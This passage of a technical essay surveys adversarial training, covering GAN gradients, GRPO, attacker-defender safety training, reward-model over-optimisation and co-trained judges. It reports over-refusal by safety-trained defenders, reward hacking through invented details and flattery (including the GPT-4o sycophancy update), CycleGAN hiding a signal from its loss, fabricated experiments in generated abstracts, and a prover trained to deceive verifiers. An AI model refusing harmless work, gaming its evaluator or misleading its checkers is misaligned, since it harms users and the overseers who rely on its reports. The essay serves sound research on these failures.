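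The first term also penalises unrealistic pictures more than a lack of variety. It is infinite if the generator ever makes a picture that can't occur in the data, but only 0.69 if it makes only cats. Arjovsky and Bottou use this to explain why generators often leave out parts of the data. This can't be the whole explanation, because generators trained to minimise the opposite divergence, which heavily penalises omissions, still tend to produce only a few kinds of picture.

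Their more serious objection concerns a nearly perfect discriminator. The non-saturating gradient contains the discriminator's slope divided by its output, and when the discriminator is nearly perfect, both are tiny and mostly error. A slope error of 0.001 contributes 1 to the gradient if the output is 0.001, but 100 if the output is 0.00001. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that the updates have infinite variance if the two errors are independent random noise, though they concede that independence is too strong an assumption. In their DCGAN experiment, the gradients did grow larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, except when the generator had already converged, and the resulting updates made the pictures clearly worse.

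### When every attempt gets the same reward

A language model trained with GRPO receives rewards but no slope from its evaluator, so it loses its signal in a different way. GRPO compares each answer only with its group's average, so if all eight answers to a problem are wrong, every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation that GRPO divides by is also 0, so programs add a small constant to it or simply set the advantages to zero.)

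If one answer is right, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331:

$$\hat A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1-0.125}{0.331} \approx +2.65, \qquad \hat A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0-0.125}{0.331} \approx -0.38.$$

According to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), the advantage of a correct answer is the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to correct ones. A group of eight with no correct answers produces no update, but a single correct answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, the largest possible in a group of that size.

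Even a perfectly accurate checker gives no signal if the problems are so hard that all eight answers are wrong, or so easy that all eight are right. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of eight identical rewards is $p^8+(1-p)^8$. That is 92% for a success rate of 1%, 43% for 10%, and under 1% for 50%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups had identical rewards at the worst point of training.

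These groups are common. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analysed a run of 16,882 steps on MATH, a set of competition problems, and found groups with identical rewards in 59% of the steps. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. Some of this rise may reflect success, because a group of eight correct answers also has identical rewards. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that loss and accuracy curves can look stable even when many groups have identical rewards, so developers need to track these groups directly.

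One response is to discard such groups. *COPO* (2025) argues that this wastes a lot of data, especially with small models, which often get every answer in a group wrong. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) instead gives every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. When every answer in a group is wrong, training then makes all of them less likely and shifts probability to other answers. On average, this raises the chance that a later group contains at least one correct answer.

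### When the defender wins too easily

In attacker-defender training, the same problem can stop both models from learning. If the defender refuses all eight versions of an attack, the attacker gets a reward of 0 each time, and the defender, whose reward is 1 minus the attacker's, gets 1 each time. Neither model receives an update, and the defender's perfect record shows only that this attacker was weak.

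Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that the defender dominates when both models start without special preparation, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than discovering a new one. They therefore first train the attacker alone against a frozen defender. The two models then take turns, each training for ten steps while the other stays fixed. The attacker gets a separate score for writing coherent prompts that pursue the assigned goal. This gives it something to learn from even when every attack fails, though a well-written attack isn't necessarily effective.

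To measure the effect of this preparation, they repeated the training without it. The table gives attack success rates in percent on four standard sets of harmful prompts, so lower is better. The trained results are averages over three runs, with standard deviations.

| Test set | Original model | Trained with attacker preparation | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8 | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 7.1 ± 1.5 |
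| WildJailbreak | 85.9 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 32.1 ± 16.9 |
| DAN | 39.3 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7 | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |

Preparation improved the average result on every test, but there were only three runs and the spreads were wide. On WildJailbreak, the spread without preparation was larger than the difference between the averages. The defender also improved a great deal without preparation, so its early dominance made training less effective here but did not stop it.

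### When refusing everything pays

A defender rewarded only for safety can get a perfect score by refusing every request. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) gives an example in which training only on attacks led a model to refuse a children's maths question about an ice cream truck.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report the worst measured case here in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. They tested a rival defence, LLM-LAT, on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. One model answered 92.4% of these requests before the training and 0.4% afterwards. A second model's rate fell from 94.8% to 55.2%.

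Bullwinkel and colleagues try to prevent this by making half of the defender's training requests harmless and rewarding relevant, detailed answers to them. A defender that refuses everything then earns full reward on the attacks but almost none on the harmless requests. Their trained defender answered 95.6% of the harmless XSTest requests, the same share as the original model. When they trained against a larger attacker, the share was 93.6%. But they never trained a version without harmless requests, so their results don't show how much those requests helped.

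The kind of harmless request used in training matters too. *MAGIC* (2026) describes a defender that trained on a fixed set of plainly worded harmful and harmless requests and learned to refuse by default when a harmless request looked like an attack. Liu and colleagues train the defender against an attacker that rewrites harmless requests to look suspicious and wins if the defender refuses them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also trains the defender to answer harmless requests, and to respond to harmful ones with safe information on a related subject.

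*CHASE* (2026) leaves harmless requests out of training because its starting model already handles them well and GRPO gets almost no gradient from them. This is risky because training on attacks could later make the model refuse some harmless requests. GRPO could correct the refusals only if those requests were in training, where the model's answers would start to get different rewards. Developers need to include them before the model refuses every time, because all the rewards would then be the same again and GRPO could no longer correct it.

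Measured refusal rates also depend on the test and the judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues quote 82.8% compliance on XSTest for Liu and colleagues' method, while Liu and colleagues report 96.0% for the same starting model. When *DACE* (2026) replaced the judge used in training, compliance with disguised harmless requests fell from 99.4% to 95.2%, a much smaller drop than the collapse under LLM-LAT.

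### Restoring a useful signal

The simplest remedy is to freeze the stronger side. Pfau and Vinyals describe this for both generative adversarial networks and actor-critic pairs. In actor-critic pairs, the size of the TD error determines when to freeze the actor or the critic. Bou and colleagues skip updates to their judge when it becomes too accurate. But a discriminator estimates the ratio between real and generated probabilities correctly only when it is optimal, so training it less gives the generator larger but less accurate corrections. Limiting the discriminator's slope, as the Wasserstein method does, avoids some of this trade-off.

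Label smoothing makes the discriminator less confident by changing its training targets, for example from 1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1. The best output then becomes

$$D_{\text{smooth}} = 0.1 + 0.8\,D^*.$$

Pfau and Vinyals say that this guarantees informative gradients, but the formula shows that the smoothed discriminator is flat wherever the perfect discriminator $D^*$ is flat. Smoothing keeps the output away from 0, but it gives the generator no gradient to follow in those regions. Pfau and Vinyals also suggest smoothing 0-or-1 rewards in reinforcement learning when the critic's gradients vanish. In GRPO this would change nothing, because subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the smoothing.

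Adding random noise to both real and generated pictures gives the generator a direction, because it makes the two distributions overlap. Suppose all the real data sit at 0 and all the generated data at 1. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the best discriminator's logit has a slope of $-1/\sigma^2$, which pushes the generated point towards 0. At $\sigma=1$, the discriminator's output at the generated point is about 0.38, so even the original loss gives a useful gradient. At $\sigma=0.1$, the output is about $2\times10^{-22}$, and the original loss gives almost none. The noise has to be large enough to make the distributions overlap substantially, but noise that large also hides fine detail. Arjovsky and Bottou suggest reducing it gradually during training.

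For language models, the closest equivalent is a graded reward. *GPT-Red* (2026) scores an attack by how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible, so a partly successful attack gets more than a complete failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues have a judge rate the answer's relevance $a$, harmfulness $c$ and detail $d$ from 0 to 10, and set the attacker's reward to $a(c+d)/200$. An answer rated 8, 2 and 3 gets 0.2, while a flat refusal gets about 0. *CHASE* grades the defender's refusals too, so the defender can learn to give better explanations even when all its answers are refusals.

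Graded rewards can't help an attacker if all eight answers are equally firm refusals. They also make GRPO sensitive to small errors by the judge, because it rescales the differences between rewards, however small. If seven failed attacks score 0 and an equally useless eighth scores 0.02 by accident, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had succeeded.

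## What goes wrong when the system being scored outruns its evaluator?

A system that gets ahead of its evaluator can raise its score by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes instead of producing better output. In a generative adversarial network, the usual result is mode collapse. With a frozen reward model, the result is over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

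### Mode collapse

A mode is a peak in a distribution, such as one of several common kinds of picture. In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few of these kinds. In the cat-and-dog example, the generator did best against a fixed discriminator by producing only dogs. With any number of kinds, the best reply to a fixed discriminator is to produce only the picture it rates highest, because the average rating of a mix can't exceed the highest rating in it. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) concludes that every ordinary generator update is a partial collapse towards a single point.

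The discriminator then catches up. Suppose the data contain four equally common kinds of picture, A to D, and the generator makes only D. The discriminator's best output falls to 0.2 for D and rises to 1 for the three missing kinds, so the generator moves to one of those. Metz and colleagues saw this with data in eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator put nearly all its points in one cluster at a time and kept moving from one cluster to another.

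The same kind of generator covered all eight clusters once Metz and colleagues changed the training rule, so its size doesn't explain why it had left some out. Their method, unrolling, simulates several further discriminator steps before each generator update and calculates the generator's gradient through those steps. The gradient therefore accounts for any drop in the discriminator's score for D that making more of D would cause. Giving the discriminator extra real steps doesn't have the same effect, because the generator's update still treats the discriminator as fixed.

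They also used the test with 1,000 combinations of three handwritten digits, and made the discriminator small. The table gives the average number of combinations the generator produced.

| Discriminator's size relative to the generator | Ordinary training | With 10 unrolled steps |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 817 |

A weaker evaluator made the collapse far worse, and unrolling, a better training rule, recovered some of the lost combinations. Unrolling didn't help consistently, since a single step with the larger discriminator covered only 524 of the 1,000 combinations. Capacity also matters, because networks of ordinary size covered all 1,000 without unrolling. Some later designs still missed combinations on the same test. Huang and colleagues list 99 for DCGAN and 940 for StyleGAN2, but all 1,000 for their own design and several other recent ones.

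The problem is hard to detect by looking at the generated pictures. Leaving out rare kinds can even make samples look better, because the typical ones remain. Metz and colleagues trained generators on small colour photographs with and without unrolling, and saw no obvious difference in quality. They did find a difference when they searched each of four generators for the closest match to each of a set of real photographs. The generator trained without unrolling gave the best match for less than 1% of the photographs.

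### A "gold" reward model in place of people

Unlike a discriminator, which eventually gives lower scores to whatever the generator overproduces, a frozen reward model never adjusts its scoring. The averaging argument still applies, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward itself.

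To measure the damage, researchers need to know the true quality of the answers at every stage of training, and asking people each time would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers used its choices to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

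They optimised in two ways, with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling changes no weights. The language model writes $n$ answers, and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. These are some of the answers a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| $n$ | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
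|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Results for a single question are noisy, but the proxy score rose sharply between 10 and 100 answers while the gold score fell below zero. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so its scores for riddles are questionable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

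### The fitted curves

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues plot it against $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of the optimised policy from the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, $\mathrm{KL}=\log n-(n-1)/n$. The curves they fitted are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and each method has its own values. With the illustrative values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the best-of-n curve looks like this:

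| $n$ | KL | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where it reaches $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ to 0.125 would therefore double the highest gold score and quadruple the KL at which it occurs. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, with height $\beta d$. With $\alpha=1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves that peak from $d=2.7$ to $4.5$ and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79.

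In the experiments, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies allowed a higher peak and more optimisation before the decline. More training data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, so the larger policy didn't over-optimise sooner, though Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

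The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to $n=1{,}000$, correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. KL isn't a fair way to compare the two methods, since reinforcement learning uses far more of it for the same gain.

This pattern can also occur without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train the policy directly on the human comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are used as the gold score.

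### Why the gap opens

Part of the gap comes from selection. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0. Among answers with proxy score $p$, the average true quality is

$$p\times\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality}+\text{variance of error}}.$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 is worth only 1 on average. Picking high scores also picks errors that raise the score, which is how a critic comes to overestimate the actions its actor chooses. But this effect alone can't produce a peak, because average worth still rises with the score, though more slowly. An answer that scores 4 would be worth 2 on average.

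Quality falls only if the evaluator's errors get worse as training proceeds. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will then write answers longer than any in those data. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, say more generally that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

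This is also why a reward model's average accuracy can mislead. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy among the best answers is what matters. A reward model may easily tell a good answer from a bad one but do little better than chance between two excellent ones. Once a policy has improved, it produces mostly these harder comparisons.

### What current models show

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each to choose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range of data. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fits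 almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both formulas imply quickly diminishing returns from extra data.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used actual reinforcement learning on policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. They asked how much of the rise in the proxy score had no matching rise in the gold score:

$$1-\frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}}.$$

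After 600 steps, the unmatched share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the models. In one run it was 7% at step 50 and 39% at step 600. The gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so nearly all the later gain in the proxy score came without a gain in the gold score. Unlike in the 2022 experiments, the gold score had no large fall. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a penalty that kept the policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues had mostly left that penalty out.

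A flat average can hide a serious change in behaviour. Wang and colleagues asked the trained policies about 300 things that don't exist, including studies, laws and towns. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before this training. Policies trained against the Llama reward model invented details in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Instead, they typically explained how to look up the answer.

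Neither reward model could check facts. One scored answers higher for confident details and the other for looking careful, and the policies learned to produce whichever raised their scores. Both reward models had the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, 79.8%, so this standard measure did not indicate which fault a policy would learn.

Larger training sets helped. In a best-of-n test with 64 answers, the unmatched share fell from 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% for those trained on 80,000. Correcting a known bias toward long answers helped less. In one pairing, answers had grown from 218 to 847 tokens. When Wang and colleagues penalised length in a different pairing, the answers became shorter, but independent judges preferred them to the starting model's answers only 60% of the time, compared with 67% without the penalty.

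### What a penalty on distance can and can't do

Many developers subtract a penalty that grows as the policy $\pi$ moves away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\kappa$ the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form, $\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\kappa}$. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers contain an invented reference, and these score 2 points more than the rest. At $\kappa=1$ their share rises to 7%, at $\kappa=0.5$ to 36%, and at $\kappa=0.2$ to 99.6%.

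So the penalty limits how far the policy exploits an error, but it would limit a real improvement just as much if 1% of the answers were truly better and scored 2 points more. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Wang and colleagues saw the gold score fall slightly after its peak when they loosened the penalty, and hardly at all when they tightened it.

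Aouad and colleagues offer a rule for how much distance to allow. In their idealised model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ the permitted KL, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains. With $M=100{,}000$ and $p=0.01$, that point is near 7. Nobody knows $p$ for a real model, however, so the rule tells developers how to change the limit as their data grow but not where to set it.

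Keeping the policy close to the original doesn't always prevent this. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. Suppose that, under the original policy, the chance of an error of at least $r$ is $1/r^3$. A new policy could produce answers with errors of a million or more once in every thousand attempts and leave its other answers unchanged. Its average reward would rise by about 1,000 at a KL divergence of only 0.034, but it would be no more useful than before.

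When errors are normally distributed, this strategy gains little reward for the KL divergence it adds. Moving one answer in a thousand to an error of at least 10 standard deviations raises the average reward by about 0.01 and the KL divergence by about 0.045. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, but the researchers caution that future sources of reward may not. Even a reward model with light tails can consistently give higher scores to answers with invented details.

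The penalty also does little to preserve variety. It penalises the policy for producing what the starting model rarely produced, but only slightly for dropping what the starting model often produced. In the cat-and-dog example, the same kind of divergence was only 0.69 for a generator that made no dogs. *ARMOR* (2026) reports this weakness in real training, where a stronger penalty sharply reduced this divergence, but the divergence in the opposite direction, which penalises omissions heavily, fell much more slowly.

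### When the objective is met in a hidden way

The problem isn't always an inflated score. CycleGAN, a system for converting between two kinds of picture, trains one generator to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn maps into photographs. Discriminators check that the results look like real maps and photographs. A further loss requires a photograph turned into a map and back to match the original. Its designers hoped this would make the map show what was in the photograph.

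Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that photographs reconstructed from generated maps were more accurate than the maps should have allowed. One photograph had a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The map showed that area as solid grey, yet the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so an ordinary map can't contain enough information to recover such details. The first generator had learned to add a faint, fine-grained pattern to the map, and the second had learned to decode it.

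Chu and colleagues confirmed this by altering the maps. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to notice, had nearly the largest effect on the reconstruction that noise could have. Compressing the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise had little effect, even though it changes a map's visible features more. The researchers could also make the second generator produce a photograph of their choice by adding a faint pattern to almost any map.

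The loss correctly showed that the two photographs matched very closely. It didn't measure whether the information had passed through the visible map. Measuring the match more accurately would have made no difference, but a test that compressed the map first would have exposed the hidden signal. Chu and colleagues advise caution with any loss that passes one network's output through another, because the first may learn to exploit the second's sensitivity to tiny changes.

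### A rising score gives no warning

When the system being scored outruns its evaluator, the training record looks like success, even though the finished model can be worse than the one developers started with. The opposite problem, an evaluator that is too strong, is visible in the record.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The recorded KL stayed below 0.01, so a KL limit would probably not have revealed the problem either. On a larger set of 320 questions, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones. The answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

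A similar problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

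According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem and some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but the company released the update because it did well in trials with users. Those trials were a weak check on a model trained partly on users' approval, because flattery could raise both the reward and the trial results.

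## Can the evaluator be kept ahead by training it too?

Training the evaluator together with the policy can keep its scores useful if the evaluator is capable enough and has the information to tell good answers from bad ones. Without that information, the policy learns to write answers that look right whether or not they are true, and training either one further won't fix this.

The best test of this so far is Reinforced Adversarial Learning, in which Bou and colleagues train a language-model judge to tell reference answers from a generator's answers.

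### The training loop

One round goes like this:

1. The generator writes several answers to each question, reasoning before it answers.
2. A program strips out the reasoning. Badly formatted answers get a reward of 0 and never reach the judge.
3. The judge reads the question and one answer, and outputs a single letter, A for "reference" or B for "generated". Its probability for A is the reward.
4. GRPO updates the generator, which changes its reasoning as well as its answers.
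5. The judge trains on reference answers labelled A and new generated answers labelled B.

The references contain no reasoning, so a judge that could see the generator's reasoning would know the source at once.

To keep the judge from getting too far ahead, Bou and colleagues skip step 5 whenever a running average of its accuracy is above 90% for multiplication or 75% for the other tasks. They skip at most 20 or 50 updates in a row, so that the judge is still trained on the generator's current answers.

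For their hardest task, writing grant abstracts, they also tried to keep the judge from forgetting earlier tricks. A third of each judge batch consisted of old answers from the last 500 rounds, together with their references. The rewards came from a copy of the judge that moved 0.5% of the way towards the trained judge after each update, much like TD3's target critics.

### When resembling a reference means being right

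In multiplication, an answer can match the references only by being correct, because every reference is the exact product. Suppose the generator gets a particular product right with probability $q$. The formula for the best discriminator then gives

$$D^*(\text{right answer}) = \frac{1}{1+q}, \qquad D^*(\text{wrong answer}) = 0.$$

A right answer gets a reward of 0.77 when $q=0.3$ and 0.53 when $q=0.9$. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so a perfect judge would train the generator just as an exact answer checker does.

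A real judge has to learn how to check the product, and it may learn to check only part of it. The product of 4,321 and 1,234 must end in 4. A judge that had learned to check only the last digit would reject 5,332,117 but reward the wrong answer 5,332,214 as much as the right one, 5,332,114.

Bou and colleagues tested this by changing the judge's size while keeping the generator fixed. Besides multiplication, they used two other tasks. In Countdown-Code, the generator must combine three or four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. In a chemistry task, it must work out a molecule's formula from a text code for its structure. The judge never had access to the checker in any task. Sizes below are in billions of parameters (B). Scores are the share of correct answers, except that Countdown-Code gives 0.2 for a readable but wrong submission.

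| Task | Generator | Trained on exact checks | Judge as large as the generator | Largest judge reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.6B | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.949 (4B) |
| Countdown-Code | 1.7B | 0.858 | 0.718 | 0.878 (32B) |
| Molecular formulas | 8B | 0.679 | 0.773 | 0.816 (32B) |

On the first two tasks, the larger judge's lead over exact checks is within the margin of error, so it is fair to call the judge as good as exact checks. On Countdown-Code, small judges stopped helping or made the generator worse, while the 32B judge did better than the exact checks after about 4,000 steps.

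The lead on chemistry is larger than the margin of error. Bou and colleagues suggest the lead arises because the judge can give different scores to eight wrong answers, while an exact check gives them all 0, so GRPO learns nothing from them. But ordinary supervised training on the reference answers scored 0.945 on this task, better than every reinforcement learning method. It scored only 0.005 on multiplication and 0.449 on Countdown-Code.

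The comparison somewhat favors the judges. Their longer runs gave them more chances at a high score, because the paper reports each model's best result on the evaluation set. The judges also had information beyond the reference answers. The Countdown-Code judge's instructions listed the rules for a valid solution, and the multiplication judge's described the reference as the exact product. I would still count the result as a real success for co-training, because a judge can know the rules of arithmetic and still be unable to apply them to a candidate answer in a single step.

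A judge's accuracy is a poor measure of how well the generator is doing. Against a generator that gets 14% of products wrong, even a perfect judge would identify the source only 57% of the time, because it can't distinguish a correct generated product from a reference. A judge that is close to guessing may be facing a generator that is always right, or one that makes mistakes the judge can't detect. Bou and colleagues could distinguish these cases only by using the hidden checker.

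### A frozen judge and the Pacific oyster

Bou and colleagues also had a generator write research abstracts without telling it the subject. The references were 5,000 medical and biomedical abstracts, and the generator could learn the subject only through its reward. One run used a co-trained judge, and the other used a frozen judge, the commercial language model Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku compared each generated abstract with a real one and tried to identify which was real. Its instructions even specified that the real abstracts were medical or biomedical.

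With Haiku, the reward rose steadily while the variety of the abstracts fell. By the end, 125 of 128 were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. Both examples in the paper describe a 28-day experiment on oysters with an average shell length of 57.2 millimetres. The repetition did not reduce the generator's reward with a frozen judge, whereas a co-trained judge can learn that an abstract about oysters is almost certainly generated. In the co-trained run, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety dipped and then returned to about its starting level.

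Freezing the judge may not explain the whole difference. Haiku is a different model from the co-trained judge, compared abstracts in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, and gave rewards of only 0 or 1.

### Grant abstracts that fooled the experts

In the hardest experiment, a generator with 32 billion parameters had to write the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health from its title. The judge had 235 billion parameters. Afterwards, biomedical PhD holders and PhD students read one real and one generated abstract for the same title and tried to pick out the generated one. Five language models took the same test. An evaluator guessing at random would be wrong half the time.

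| Writer of the abstract | People fooled | Language models fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Generator before adversarial training | 44% | at most 4% |
| Generator after adversarial training | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The margin of error on the 55% is 9 percentage points, so the experts did no better than guessing. The margin also makes the rise from 44% weak evidence of improvement, since the experts were already close to guessing before the training began. The change is much clearer for the language models. They still detected most of the generated abstracts, but the training had removed many of the signs they relied on. The three commercial models wrote from a prompt, without training on the references, so their scores don't show how well they could do this task.

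The later abstracts were more coherent as scientific arguments. They proposed hypotheses, based them on preliminary findings and planned experiments to test them. But the generator had received only a title, so it had no findings to base them on. One abstract, on kidney injury, reports that the applicants' treatment had already worked in mice, and better than a leading experimental drug. It fooled all five language models and most of the experts who read it.

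The real abstract for that title also reports preliminary results in mice, for a different treatment. Real applicants often have such results, so mentioning them makes an abstract look real, and the judge rewards it. The judge can't detect whether anyone did the experiment. The same reward had produced correct answers in multiplication, but here the generator would report experiments that never took place even at equilibrium, where the generated abstracts have the same distribution as the real ones.

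Bou and colleagues suggest giving real research results to both the generator and the judge. The judge could then check an abstract's claims against those results, though it would still have to learn how to do this.

### Adding a discriminator to another reward

A co-trained evaluator can also compensate for the weaknesses of a frozen one. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to accompany a musician's melody with chords in real time. Most of its reward came from frozen networks that score how well the chords fit the melody. Models trained this way tend to repeat a few safe chords, and one musician complained that an earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

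Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that learns to tell the model's chord sequences from those in real songs. It receives only the chords, so it can't judge whether they fit the melody, but it can learn that real songs don't repeat two chords endlessly. To stop it from getting too far ahead of the model, they updated it only when the model had recently been fooling it, which meant that it rated the model's chords, on average, roughly 63% likely to be real. After a warm-up, it trained in only 27 of 800 rounds.

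In the results below, harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct patterns in the chords.

| Chords from | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained only to imitate songs | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
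| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator consistently restored most of the lost diversity across three training runs. The gain in harmony is about as large as the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance. Twelve experienced musicians played with the new model and found that it adapted faster and gave them more control than the earlier system. But the earlier system had trained on fewer songs, so their ratings don't isolate the effect of the discriminator.

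The balance between the rewards matters. When Wu and colleagues doubled the discriminator's weight, harmony fell to 0.456. When they removed hand-written penalties for faults such as invalid output and long silences, the model exploited the remaining rewards with malformed chord sequences. The discriminator didn't prevent this, even though the real songs contained no such sequences. A simple rule against invalid output fixed most of the problem.

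### Training against a deliberate deceiver

In these methods the generator fools the evaluator only as a side effect of seeking reward, whereas prover-verifier games train a model specifically to fool it. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, a 2024 paper by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, used school mathematics problems with known answers. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. The verifier then trained on solutions from both, including the most convincing mistakes the sneaky prover could find.

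Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate, though less accurate than a model trained only to be correct. People with limited time got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's, so the game also produced a model better at misleading people.

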